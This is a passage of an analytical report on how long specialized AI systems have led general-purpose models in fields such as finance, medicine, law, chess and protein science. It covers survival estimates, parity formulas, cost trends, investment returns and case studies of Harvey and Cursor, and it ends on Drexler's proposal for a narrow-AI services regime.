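The general model can still take over much of the work around the specialized model. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Mythos 5, given protein design software and no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose where on a target a new protein should attach, selected and ran the design programs, and recovered when something failed. Two months later, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its individual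 designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. A specialist historically needed weeks or months for each target.

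## How long leads lasted, and what separates short leads from long ones

Specialized systems have led general models for periods ranging from about a month, for BloombergGPT, to six years so far, in protein structure prediction. The table lists 14 leads from eight fields. A plus sign marks a lead that is still going, measured up to 5 December 2026.

| Domain | Specialist and start of lead | General model and parity date | Months | Measure | Did specialists regain the lead? |
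|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, May 2023 | 1–2 | Public finance tests | Yes, on other tasks in 2026 |
| Finance | Bridgewater's document sorter, June 2026 | None yet | 5+ | Agreement with investors | Still ahead |
| Finance | Text-to-SQL model, August 2026 | None yet | 3+ | Corrected BIRD test | Still ahead |
| Medicine | Med-PaLM, December 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 | MedQA | Yes, with Med-PaLM 2 |
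| Medicine | Med-PaLM 2, May 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023 | 6 | MedQA | Yes, on doctors' questions in 2026 |
| Medicine | OpenEvidence, June 2026 | None yet | 5+ | Physicians' preferences | Still ahead |
| Programming | AlphaCode, February 2022 | o1, September 2024, or o3, December 2024 | 31–35 | Codeforces | Yes, with o1-ioi |
| Programming | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | 5 | 2024 IOI problems | Not shown |
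| Mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 12 | IMO medals | Not shown |
| Mathematics | Trained Lean provers, July 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5 with a scaffold, January 2026 | 18 | Proofs in Lean | Unclear |
| Translation | Dedicated systems, February 2019 | GPT-4, December 2023, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | 58–69 | WMT contests | In one language pair |
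| Chess | Stockfish, November 2022 | None yet | 48+ | Strength in play | Still ahead |
| Weather | Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | None yet | 48+ | Forecast accuracy | Still ahead |
| Proteins | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | None yet | 72+ | Accuracy of structures | Still ahead |

The table leaves out two narrower reopened leads, Algharb's in English-to-Chinese translation and Darwin's on MedQA. It also treats the trained Lean provers as a single lead, although several companies held it in turn.

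### The typical length, with and without unfinished leads

Eight of the leads have ended. They lasted 1, 3, 5, 6, 12, 18, 31 and 58 months, using the lower figure where the table gives a range. The median is 9 months. The average is about 17 months, and translation's 58-month lead accounts for about 7 of those.

These figures are too low because they ignore the six unfinished leads, which include three of the four longest. Adding the unfinished leads at their present length wouldn't fix this, since it would treat all six as if they ended today. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan-Meier method. An unfinished lead counts for as long as it is known to have lasted, then drops out of the calculation:

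S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every ending up to time t

S(t) is the estimated share of leads that last longer than t months. For each length at which a lead ended, n is the number of leads known to have lasted at least that long, and d is the number that ended at that length.

BloombergGPT's lead was the shortest of the 14, at one month, and Med-PaLM's was the second shortest. Of the 12 longer leads, the text-to-SQL lead can't yet be compared with o1-ioi's, because it is only three months old and nobody knows whether it will reach five. That leaves 11 leads for that comparison.

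| Length in months | Leads known to have lasted that long | Share that lasted longer | Estimated share of all leads that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 3 | 13 | 12/13 | 86% |
| 5 | 11 | 10/11 | 78% |
| 6 | 8 | 7/8 | 68% |
| 12 | 7 | 6/7 | 58% |
| 18 | 6 | 5/6 | 49% |
| 31 | 5 | 4/5 | 39% |
| 58 | 2 | 1/2 | 19% |

The median lead is 18 months, the point at which the estimate first falls below half. That is twice the figure from finished leads alone. The method can't give an average because the longest lead hasn't ended, so the estimate never reaches zero. Using the higher figures from the ranges would not change any of the percentages, because the leads would still end in the same order.

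### Why 18 months isn't a reliable figure

Excluding BloombergGPT, which may never have led the frontier models, raises the median lead sharply, to 31 months, and the share of leads lasting longer than 18 months from 49% to 52%. Counting only the first lead in each field also gives a median of 31 months. Even if the 14 leads were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 49% share would run from about 19% to 78%.

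These cases aren't a random sample. People remember BloombergGPT because an expensive specialist lost its lead so quickly, and o1-ioi because its own maker made it obsolete. A fraud detection system that has beaten general models for years won't be counted if nobody publishes a comparison, which probably makes leads look shorter than they are. Specialists that never led are also left out, which makes leads look longer.

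Start dates are also debatable. Counting the translation lead from 2016 would make it about eight years long and raise the average of the finished leads from 17 months to about 21. It wouldn't change either median, because translation is already the longest finished lead. Counting the chess lead from 1997 wouldn't change the medians either.

The Kaplan-Meier method also assumes that ongoing leads will end at the same rate as others that reached the same age. That is hard to believe when one lead belongs to a text-to-SQL model with published training data and another belongs to AlphaFold.

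### Specialists in other fields

Studies of education and science suggest that many specialized models have no lead over general ones. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and two built for education, InnoSpark-235B and a version of it trained to be safer. On practical teaching, such as explaining a concept or guiding a student through a problem, InnoSpark scored 87.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.6. On questions of educational judgment, such as how best to support a struggling student, InnoSpark scored 65.9 and Gemini scored 75.3. The education models beat two of the seven general models on practical teaching, though that part of the test had only 45 items.

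Jiang and colleagues report that general models reached or passed the education models' scores within months of their release, through ordinary version updates. That fits the short leads in finance and medicine. But the published scores come from a single round of tests, so they don't show when general models caught up or how far ahead the education models had been.

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, general models beat science models by about 12 points on average, and the best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9% against 29.0% for the best science model. These results are weaker evidence than they seem. All four science models belong to the Intern family, because few other science models can read the images in the test, and one of them, Intern-S1-Pro, counted as a general model in the comparison on protein tasks. *Science Edge Evaluation* also cautions that it can't separate the effect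 of specialization from differences in size and training.

Finance has similar cases. In *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 61.5% on financial tasks, while the best finance model averaged 35.7%. The finance model also scored 5.6 points below Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, so its size doesn't explain its low score.

The 14-billion-parameter neuroscience model is an exception, with a lead of 3.8 to 5.8 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* describes turning one textbook into a network of about 20,000 linked facts, then generating training questions from it. The test questions chained together more facts than any training question, but they came from the same network, which favors the specialist.

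Language models wrote and checked the neuroscience questions, so some may be faulty, and a few faulty questions can matter when the lead is this small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used tests, ranging from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. The neuroscience study also can't show how long the lead lasted, because it compared the specialist with only one frontier model.

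### A formula for the time to parity

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a lead will last:

T = L / (g − s)

L is the specialist's lead in points, g is the number of points general models gain each year on the same test, and s is the number the specialist gains each year. If s is at least as large as g, general models never catch up.

The makers of a fixed specialist never update it, so s is zero and T is L / g. The neuroscience model averaged 89.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.8%, a lead of 4.7 points. Nobody has measured how fast general models improve on that test, but their progress on other tests suggests a range. The best general score on Bridgewater's tasks rose by 1 point in 11 weeks, or about 4.7 points a year. At that pace, the neuroscience lead would last a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Epoch AI lists Claude 3 Opus at 47% in February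 2024 and Grok 4 at 87% in July 2025. At that pace, about 29 points a year, the lead would last two months.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) shows a new general model outperforming a specialized model built on an older one. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 15.8 out of 100 at finding errors in financial documents, slightly better than its base model. Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger general model from the next generation, scored 40.0. On this task, the new generation improved the score far more than the financial training did. Dianjin had trained on other financial tasks, such as answering questions, so finding errors wasn't its strongest skill.

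A specialist that its makers rebuild on each new base model behaves differently. Its lead has two parts:

L = points added by fine-tuning − points by which the base model trails the frontier

The base model for the neuroscience specialist, Qwen3-14B, scored 78.1%, which was 6.7 points behind Gemini. Training added 11.4 points, which put the specialist 4.7 points ahead. If each newer open-weight model also trails the frontier by 6.7 points and the same training still adds 11.4, a specialist rebuilt on the newer model will keep that lead however fast general models improve, because it gains as much as they do (g − s is zero).

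In practice the training will probably add less each time, because newer base models start with more neuroscience knowledge. If the gain shrinks by 3 points a year while the gap between base models and the frontier stays the same, then g − s is 3 and the lead lasts 4.7 / 3, or about 1.6 years. The gap can also change. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the best closed model was 0.5% ahead of the best open-weight one in August 2024 and 3.3% ahead in March 2026. A specialist near the top of the scale also has little room to improve. The neuroscience model can gain at most 10.5 more points, so if a general model keeps improving, the difference between their scores will eventually be too small for the test to measure.

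Specialist teams also have to rebuild often enough to keep their lead. The neuroscience team has a year to produce a new version if general models gain 4.7 points a year, but two months if they gain 29. A team that falls behind can still regain the lead with a better base model, which would explain why specialists lost and then regained it on MedQA.

Some evidence suggests that newer specialists do much better than old ones. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) describes a finance model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 74.6% across a set of financial tests, ahead of every earlier finance model in the comparison. It nearly matched Qwen3-32B, a general model four times its size, which scored 74.7%. But Qwen3-32B is only mid-sized, and frontier models are much larger.

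### How fast general models improve

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year.

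This change of pace violates the formula's assumption that g stays constant. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score rose from 126.2 to 130.0, or about 3 points a year. At that rate, a specialist with a lead equivalent to 10 points in mid-2024 would have kept it for more than three years. At the pace that followed, the lead would have lasted about nine months. AlphaCode's successor lost its programming lead to reasoning models just as this faster period began.

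The model at the top of the index also changes much more often than it used to. GPT-4 led for 352 days. None of the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, lasted 100 days, and their median was about seven weeks. If a study takes six months to publish, the best general model will typically have changed three or four times by then. This is one reason a specialist's lead is often out of date by the time people read about it.

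Frequent changes at the top don't prove rapid progress, though. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that each step is now smaller. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run by scoring only 0.3 points higher, and the uncertainty on its score was about ten times that. The increase of 14 points a year is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than the number of times the lead changed.

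Specialists have kept their leads longer than general models keep leads over one another. The median lead is 9 or 18 months for specialists, depending on how it is calculated, and seven weeks for general models. This is probably because the leading general models come from rival companies with similar methods and data, while a specialist usually has something its rivals lack or haven't tried to get.

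The index is also a weak guide to how well a model does any particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top in November 2026, yet neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. Chess is a more extreme example, since general models gained more than 30 points on the index after GPT-4 and still play far worse than Stockfish.

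### How long a cost advantage lasts

A specialized system can also lead on cost, and that lead shrinks too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. It falls faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than in game puzzles (7- to 10-fold). The rate of decline is 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

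The same formula works for cost if all its terms are logarithms, because costs fall by a proportion each year rather than by a fixed amount. GPT-5.5 cost 13.8 times as much per task as Bridgewater's specialist. If the specialist's cost stays the same and GPT-5.5's level of performance gets 13 times cheaper each year, then:

T = log 13.8 / log 13 ≈ 1.0 year

If the cost of general models falls 5-fold a year, a general model would match the specialist on cost in 1.6 years. It would still be 6.5 points less accurate, unless general models had also improved on the task. The specialist's cost would probably fall too, since its makers can move to a smaller base model or cheaper chips.

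Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, so a company can't expect to profit for long from a fixed level of ability. The same reasoning applies to a specialized model that isn't updated and whose only advantage is that it is small and cheap.

### Testing the explanations

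The table compares nine groups of leads with six possible explanations. The last column involves some guesswork, because companies rarely say what they train for.

| Lead | Months | Answers in public text | Automatic check | Private labels | Mainly numerical data | Deep search | General developers had a reason to train for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public finance tests | 1–2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Some |
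| Medical exams | 3–6 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Programming contests | 31–35, then 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some | Yes |
| Mathematics | 12–18 | Yes | Yes, in Lean | No | No | Some | Yes |
| Translation | 58–69 | Yes | Unreliable | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bridgewater's documents | 5+ | No | No | Yes | No | No | Little |
| Chess | 48+ | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Weather | 48+ | No | Yes, afterwards | No | Yes | No | Little |
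| Protein structure | 72+ | No | Yes, by experiment | No | Yes | No | Some |

Leads were shortest where the internet already contained most of what a model needed to know, as in finance and medicine. Jiang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for education, where a stronger base model may have already learned most of what specialized training was meant to add. But the internet also contained huge numbers of translations and programs, and specialized systems in those fields kept their leads for years. Public text evidently makes it possible for a general model to catch up, but doesn't determine when.

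**Automatic checking.** General models caught up with specialized ones in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and checking helped them do it. A checker gives a specialist no lasting advantage if any developer can use it. Bridgewater's lead is in a task that no computer can check. Most of the cases here are therefore evidence against the view of Jiang and colleagues, who argue that specialization has lasted best where a computer can check the answers, because developers can then train against a clear target.

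Specialized systems can keep their lead even on tasks where answers can be checked. Chess moves can be checked against an engine, weather forecasts against later measurements, and protein structures against experiments, yet specialized systems still lead in all three. A general model also needs some skill at the task before it can learn from such checks, and somebody has to decide to train it.

**Private labels** are the most plausible explanation for Bridgewater's lead, and they fit a wider pattern in finance. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) concludes from earlier work that financial training helps a lot with simple tasks such as classifying text, but doesn't close the gap with frontier models on complex reasoning. FinMA, an older finance model, still scores 97.2% on classifying headlines, although *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* finds that it struggles with harder problems. In classification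 tasks like these, a model mostly has to learn how a particular group of people applies its labels.

It's too early to say that private labels make leads last. Bridgewater's lead has lasted five months so far, less time than Med-PaLM 2's did. The text-to-SQL model also complicates the pattern, because writing database queries involves more than classification and its makers have published their labels.

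Specialized systems may keep their leads longer when the data isn't text. Among systems that learn from measurements, the two longest leads that haven't ended are in weather and protein structure, which fits this explanation. The best evidence comes from comparing tasks within protein science. General models have beaten some specialists when the answer is a label or a ranking, but they do barely better than chance when they have to write out coordinates. Both kinds of task are in biology, so a lack of interest in the subject can't explain the difference.

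General models face two obstacles. The first is missing training data, which developers can add, as they seem to have done with protein sequences. The second is the size of the output. If a general model used a specialized component to produce that output, it would be hard to say which kind of system had caught up.

**Deep search.** Only chess depends on examining millions of positions per second. Programming and mathematics also involve search, but general models succeeded with far fewer attempts because they could test each one and learn from the result. A general model can also write a program that searches, so search is an obstacle only when the model has to play unaided.

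**Developers' incentives.** Incentives could explain why the lead is long in chess, where AI companies gain little from a better model, and was shorter in programming, where they had good reason to improve. But they had at least as much reason to want good translation, and the lead there lasted longer than any other that has ended. A lack of incentive and the need for deep search could each explain the long lead in chess, so we can't tell from chess which matters more. Training a frontier model seriously on chess would help answer the question, but nobody seems to have published such an attempt.

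### The effect of when a lead began

A lead's starting date explains its length about as well as anything in the table. The eight finished leads began over more than five years, from February 2019 to September 2024, but all ended within three years, between March 2023 and January 2026. General models became good at many things in the later period, so specialists that started earlier tended to have longer leads.

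Of the eight known leads that began after GPT-4's release in March 2023, five ended after 1 to 18 months, and the other three are less than six months old. These leads have had limited time to run, since even one that began in March 2023 and never ended would be less than four years old.

Unlike the early translation systems, a new specialized system would face strong general models from its first day, so AlphaCode's 31-month lead and translation's 58-month lead are poor guides to how long it would stay ahead. The chess, weather and protein leads are better evidence of durability, because they have lasted through the whole period in which the others ended.

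### The "bitter lesson"

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that search and learning eventually perform better because they are general methods that can use growing computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

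Programming contests fit this pattern well. OpenAI's engineers designed o1-ioi's selection method by hand, and o3, after more reinforcement learning, did better without most of it. Gemini replacing AlphaProof at the IMO fits less well, because AlphaProof had also learned mainly through large-scale training.

Bridgewater's result fits Sutton's lesson poorly so far. The frontier models had far more computing power behind them, but the investors' knowledge, supplied as labels, mattered more. In formal mathematics, people designed the scaffold that made Gemini 3.1 Pro competitive with trained provers. Sutton might reply that both advantages will disappear as models improve. Because his lesson sets no deadline, it is hard to test against a lead that is only months old.

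A more basic difficulty with using the lesson to predict that general models will win is that developers can use Sutton's "general methods", which work in many fields, to build a system that does only one thing. Stockfish and GraphCast are both specialized systems that support his argument. Stockfish plays chess using search and a network trained to evaluate positions. GraphCast was trained on decades of weather data and beat a physical model that scientists had built from their knowledge of the atmosphere.

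## What this implies for investing in narrow systems

A specialist pays for itself if it earns enough before general models catch up, or if its owner still has something valuable afterwards.

### Expected return

Suppose a specialist costs C to build and, while it leads, brings in b a month more than the best general model would. Each month there is a probability h that a general model catches up. If h stays constant, the lead lasts 1/h months on average, so:

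expected return = b / h

The investment makes money on average if b/h is greater than C. For example, a hypothetical specialized system that costs $600,000 and brings in $50,000 a month has to stay ahead of general models for 12 months to break even.

| Monthly risk of losing the lead | Average lead | Expected return | Expected profit | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | $500,000 | −$100,000 | 69% |
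| 4% | 25 months | $1,250,000 | +$650,000 | 36% |

The 4% project is a good investment on average, but it loses money more than a third of the time, because a few very long leads pull up the average.

The two median leads calculated earlier, 9 months and 18 months, correspond to monthly risks of about 7.4% and 3.8%. The project makes about $75,000 at the higher risk and about $720,000 at the lower one. Neither median is a reliable guide to a particular project, so an investor should assume a higher risk where the public internet contains most of the answers, and a lower one where success depends on private judgments or on measurements.

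### Rebuilding and waiting

When a specialized system loses its lead, rebuilding it on a newer base model costs less than the first version did, because the team already has labels and tests. If those made up $400,000 of the original $600,000, a rebuild costs $200,000. At a monthly risk of 10%, a successful rebuild returns $500,000 on average, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 40%. If the chance is above 60%, the prospect of a single rebuild makes the original project profitable.

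An investor can also wait to see how good the next general models are. Suppose the investor thinks monthly risks of 10% and 4% are equally likely, and that three months of watching would show which is right. Building now has an expected profit of $275,000. Waiting lets the investor avoid the bad project but carries a 12% chance of missing the good one, for an expected profit of about $288,000. The gain from waiting is small, and three months will rarely be enough to show which risk is right.

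Waiting is more useful if the investor writes a test for the task and runs each new general model on it. The results show how fast general models are improving at that task, and the investor will need the test anyway if it goes ahead with a narrow system.

### What the owner keeps after parity

When general models catch up with a narrow system, its trained weights lose most of their value unless they are cheaper to run. Expert labels, tests, data rights and customer relationships can remain useful. Chen and Burch (2026), writing for the investment firm Contrary in *The Case for Specialized AI*, call proprietary data the most durable advantage an AI company can have. They also expect products built into a customer's daily work to be hard to replace.

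Chen and Burch are less convincing when they argue that specialized models consistently beat general ones. One of their examples is Med-PaLM 2's score on MedQA, which GPT-4 had beaten more than two years before they published. Another is a legal model from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Lawyers preferred the model to GPT-4, but by the time Chen and Burch published, Harvey had said it was changing its strategy because general models had improved so much.

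Tests also become less useful as general models improve. General models' scores on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's test of legal work, rose from about 60% to 90%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Harvey responded by adding more countries, areas of law and research tasks to the test.

### Harvey: from a custom model to general ones, and back

Harvey first tried fine-tuning models through public services and adding retrieval, but neither was good enough for case-law research. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, Harvey and OpenAI then trained a custom model with the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of extra data, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to the whole United States. Lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete. Harvey was still developing case-law models with OpenAI in May 2024, when LawNext (2024) described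 customization as the company's trademark.

On 13 May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that it would also use models from Anthropic and Google. It said general models had become better at basic legal reasoning, so it could concentrate on carrying out tasks, using each firm's knowledge and working with users. In less than a year, seven models had overtaken the system Harvey first tested on BigLaw Bench. Harvey could therefore get better results by switching models, but it tested them inside its own product, so the result doesn't show that the product had lost its value. Gabe Pereyra, a Harvey co-founder, had advised other companies to work on harder problems, so that better models wouldn't solve them "as a side effect".

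By 22 August 2026, Harvey had trained its own specialist model, Tenet, from the open-weight model Kimi K3. Harvey used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, each with a short request from a partner, a set of client documents and an expert's list of what a good answer must contain. It used no customer data. Training took two months on about 150 chips, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, excluding any payments to experts.

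Harvey says it wants to build leading legal AI from open-weight models and let law firms own specialized models. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that the model, Tenet, is meant to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product, even though OpenAI is one of Harvey's backers. Privacy may be another reason for Harvey to build its own model, since it can set its own terms for a model it controls. When Harvey began offering Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model optional because Anthropic would keep customers' documents, generally for 30 days (Harvey, 2026).

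Tenet passed 19.7% of tasks on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3, according to Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet. To pass a task, an answer must meet all of its roughly 50 criteria. Tenet ranked second on this test. It ranked first on a separate set of contract tasks, but beat Kimi K3 by only 2 points, or one task out of 50. On a third test, of corporate legal work, Tenet scored 74.0% and Kimi K3 58.8%. More than half of that gain came from Harvey's scaffold, which raised Kimi K3's score to 67.5% without further training.

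Three months later, Tenet had probably fallen further behind. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a corrected version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of tasks and Meta's Muse Ember passed 25.0%. Vals AI doesn't list Tenet, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable. But Kimi K3 passed 12.9% on the new version, so if Tenet kept its advantage over Kimi K3, it would pass roughly 22% to 24%.

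### Cursor: from a coding specialist to a general model

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, went in the opposite direction in March 2026, when it released Composer 2, a coding specialist built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose this base for its speed and its results on internal tests, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team trained it further on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in the same scaffold that customers use. This added training was substantial; The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) cites an employee's estimate that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model.

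Composer 2.5 used the same base but 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software, up from 73.7% for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 77.8%. Composer 2.5 was therefore close to the frontier but not clearly ahead, and its main attraction was its price, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts at a fraction of what its leading competitors charge.

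Cursor then helped build a general model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Cursor says it trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of data about how people and AI agents work in its software. It calls Grok 4.5 the first model it has built for more than software engineering. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and said access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that are cheaper to run.

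Cursor's data kept its value through this change because it was as useful for training Grok as for training a specialized model. Cursor also has a test drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions, which it can run on any model.

### Why specialists depend on open-weight models

A company that can't afford to train its own base model could fine-tune a closed one, but only if the model's developer allows it. The developer also decides which training methods the company can use and how much it pays to run the fine-tuned model. Harvey needed OpenAI's help to build its case-law model. With Kimi K3, it could choose its own training method and partners.

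Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the gap was about three months on 3 December. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The true gap may be larger, because *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can more easily train for.

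Training adds to the delay. If a team starts with a base model three months behind the frontier and trains it for two months, the base is five months behind by the time the specialist is ready. At the two rates of progress used earlier for general models, about 5 and 29 points a year, the frontier gains about 2 or 12 points in five months. Training that adds 9 points, as Tenet's did, would therefore put the specialist 7 points ahead at the slower rate but 3 points behind at the faster one.

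A model with weaker general ability can still do better on a particular job. Kimi K3 passed 12.9% of the legal tasks in Vals AI's test, while Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, passed 5.0%. A team should therefore test candidate base models on its own task before choosing one.

Open-weight developers are also catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the period of reliable agents. Closed models had improved in the meantime, so matching these models did not mean reaching the frontier. Faster open-weight progress gives specialists better base models, but their customers also get better free alternatives.

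Many of these specialists depend on Chinese developers. When Composer 2 came out, Tunguz calculated that leading Chinese open-weight models were seven weeks old on average and American ones eight months old. In December, Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind the frontier, so a company that avoids Chinese models roughly doubles its lag. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but it can't rebuild on newer models if the developer stops publishing them or a government bans their use.

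### Will the next general model absorb the gain?

An influential 2025 position paper from NVIDIA researchers, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argued that AI agents spend much of their time on a few narrow, repetitive tasks, which small models can do well enough at far lower cost. Large general models would handle only the rest. This argument holds even if large models do the narrow tasks better.

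Some of Harvey's results support investing in narrow systems. Harvey fine-tuned the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to extract information from up to 10,000 documents at a time. The fine-tuned model beat the best alternatives by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive work like this, which should attract more investment in efficient specialized models.

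In a Financial Times analysis, *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) accept that specialized models have often matched only the previous generation of frontier models. But they think a model tuned to one company's private knowledge, like Bridgewater's, could stay ahead for longer than one tuned to a whole profession.

Their example of a short-lived gain is an earlier legal experiment by Harvey and Fireworks AI. A fine-tuned version of Kimi K2.6 matched the frontier models, but Anthropic had released a stronger Claude Opus a few days before the results came out. Fireworks AI reports that the specialist passed 15 of 100 tasks for $84, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14 for $954. A difference of one task could easily be chance, so the specialist's real advantage was its lower cost.

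Frontier developers can buy expertise too, which supports the view that general models will absorb such gains. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that these companies hire professionals to improve their training data. Developers can also sell specialized versions of their own models, as OpenAI began doing in September 2026 with a legal version of GPT-6 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users*, 2026). In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a later legal version scored 20.8%, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra. The legal version has a built-in index for legal searches, so the gain may not come from training. Either way, specialization can improve results while the profit goes to the company that owns the general model.

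The disagreement depends largely on whether a developer of general models can obtain the missing knowledge. Any developer can hire lawyers to teach a model to review contracts, but only Bridgewater's investors can say which articles they find useful. A company's private model therefore probably has a lower monthly risk of losing its lead than a model for a whole profession. It also has only one customer, so b may be lower too. The company also needs its staff to cooperate, and they may not want to help if they think the model will replace them.

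### Keeping a specialist because it is cheaper

Once a specialist exists, the cost of building it is spent and shouldn't affect whether to keep it. After parity, it is worth keeping as long as:

tasks per month × (general model's cost per task − specialist's cost per task) > monthly upkeep

The fine-tuned version of Kimi K2.6 cost $8.70 less per task than Claude Opus 4.7. A firm with 5,000 such tasks a month would save $43,500, so it should keep the fine-tuned model if monthly upkeep costs $10,000, even if the two models are equally accurate.

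That saving may not last. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a general model will match the specialist's cost in about 11 months. Muse Ember already costs 12 cents a task on Vals AI's legal test, while Tenet cost $5.92 on an earlier version of the test.

The price of running a model can also be a small part of the total cost. Artificial Analysis found 0.62 serious hallucinations per legal task for Muse Wonder Full, a larger model from Meta, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A lawyer who finds and corrects these mistakes will soon cost more than any of these models. Low running costs are therefore a better reason to keep a specialized model for sorting thousands of documents than for writing a few important memos.

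### Public funders

A public funder can count everyone's benefits, including those a commercial investor would ignore because it can't charge for them. Suppose the $600,000 specialist with a 10% monthly risk is a scientific tool, and three laboratories each gain $50,000 a month from it. The expected return is $1.5 million, so the project is a good use of public money, even though a company with one customer would expect only $500,000 and lose money.

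Scientific results also remain useful after the system that produced them loses its lead. If a general model matched AlphaFold tomorrow, biologists could still use the structures AlphaFold has already predicted. If a specialized system can find software flaws six months before general models can, developers have time to fix them before attackers have the same ability. The lead has to be long enough for people to act on the results, so a funder should make sure somebody is ready to use them.

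Publishing labels and tests makes sense for a public funder, even though it may shorten a specialized system's lead over general models, because a funder that wants better medical or safety tools benefits whichever model improves. A company that publishes its labels also helps its competitors. Public money achieves much less if a company would have built the tool anyway, or if a general model is about to make it unnecessary.

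## Whether a narrow-AI regime could stay competitive

A company whose specialized model falls behind can switch to a general one, as Harvey did in 2025. A narrow-AI regime rules out that switch, so it can stay competitive only if its specialized models keep their leads or everyone else gives up general models too.

### Drexler's services and Aguirre's tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the best-known case for doing without a single all-purpose AI. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a bounded task. Some of these systems build new services when customers want something that doesn't exist yet. Drexler argues that together the systems could do anything people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI).

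In engineering design, for example, one component would discuss with the customer what to build, and another would turn the conversation into a technical specification. Others would generate, simulate and score designs, and people would choose among them. Developers could test each component separately, limit what it knows and have competing systems check its work.

Drexler doesn't claim that this arrangement would last by itself. Services that can build any AI system could also build AGI, and he expects someone to do so "unless actively prevented".

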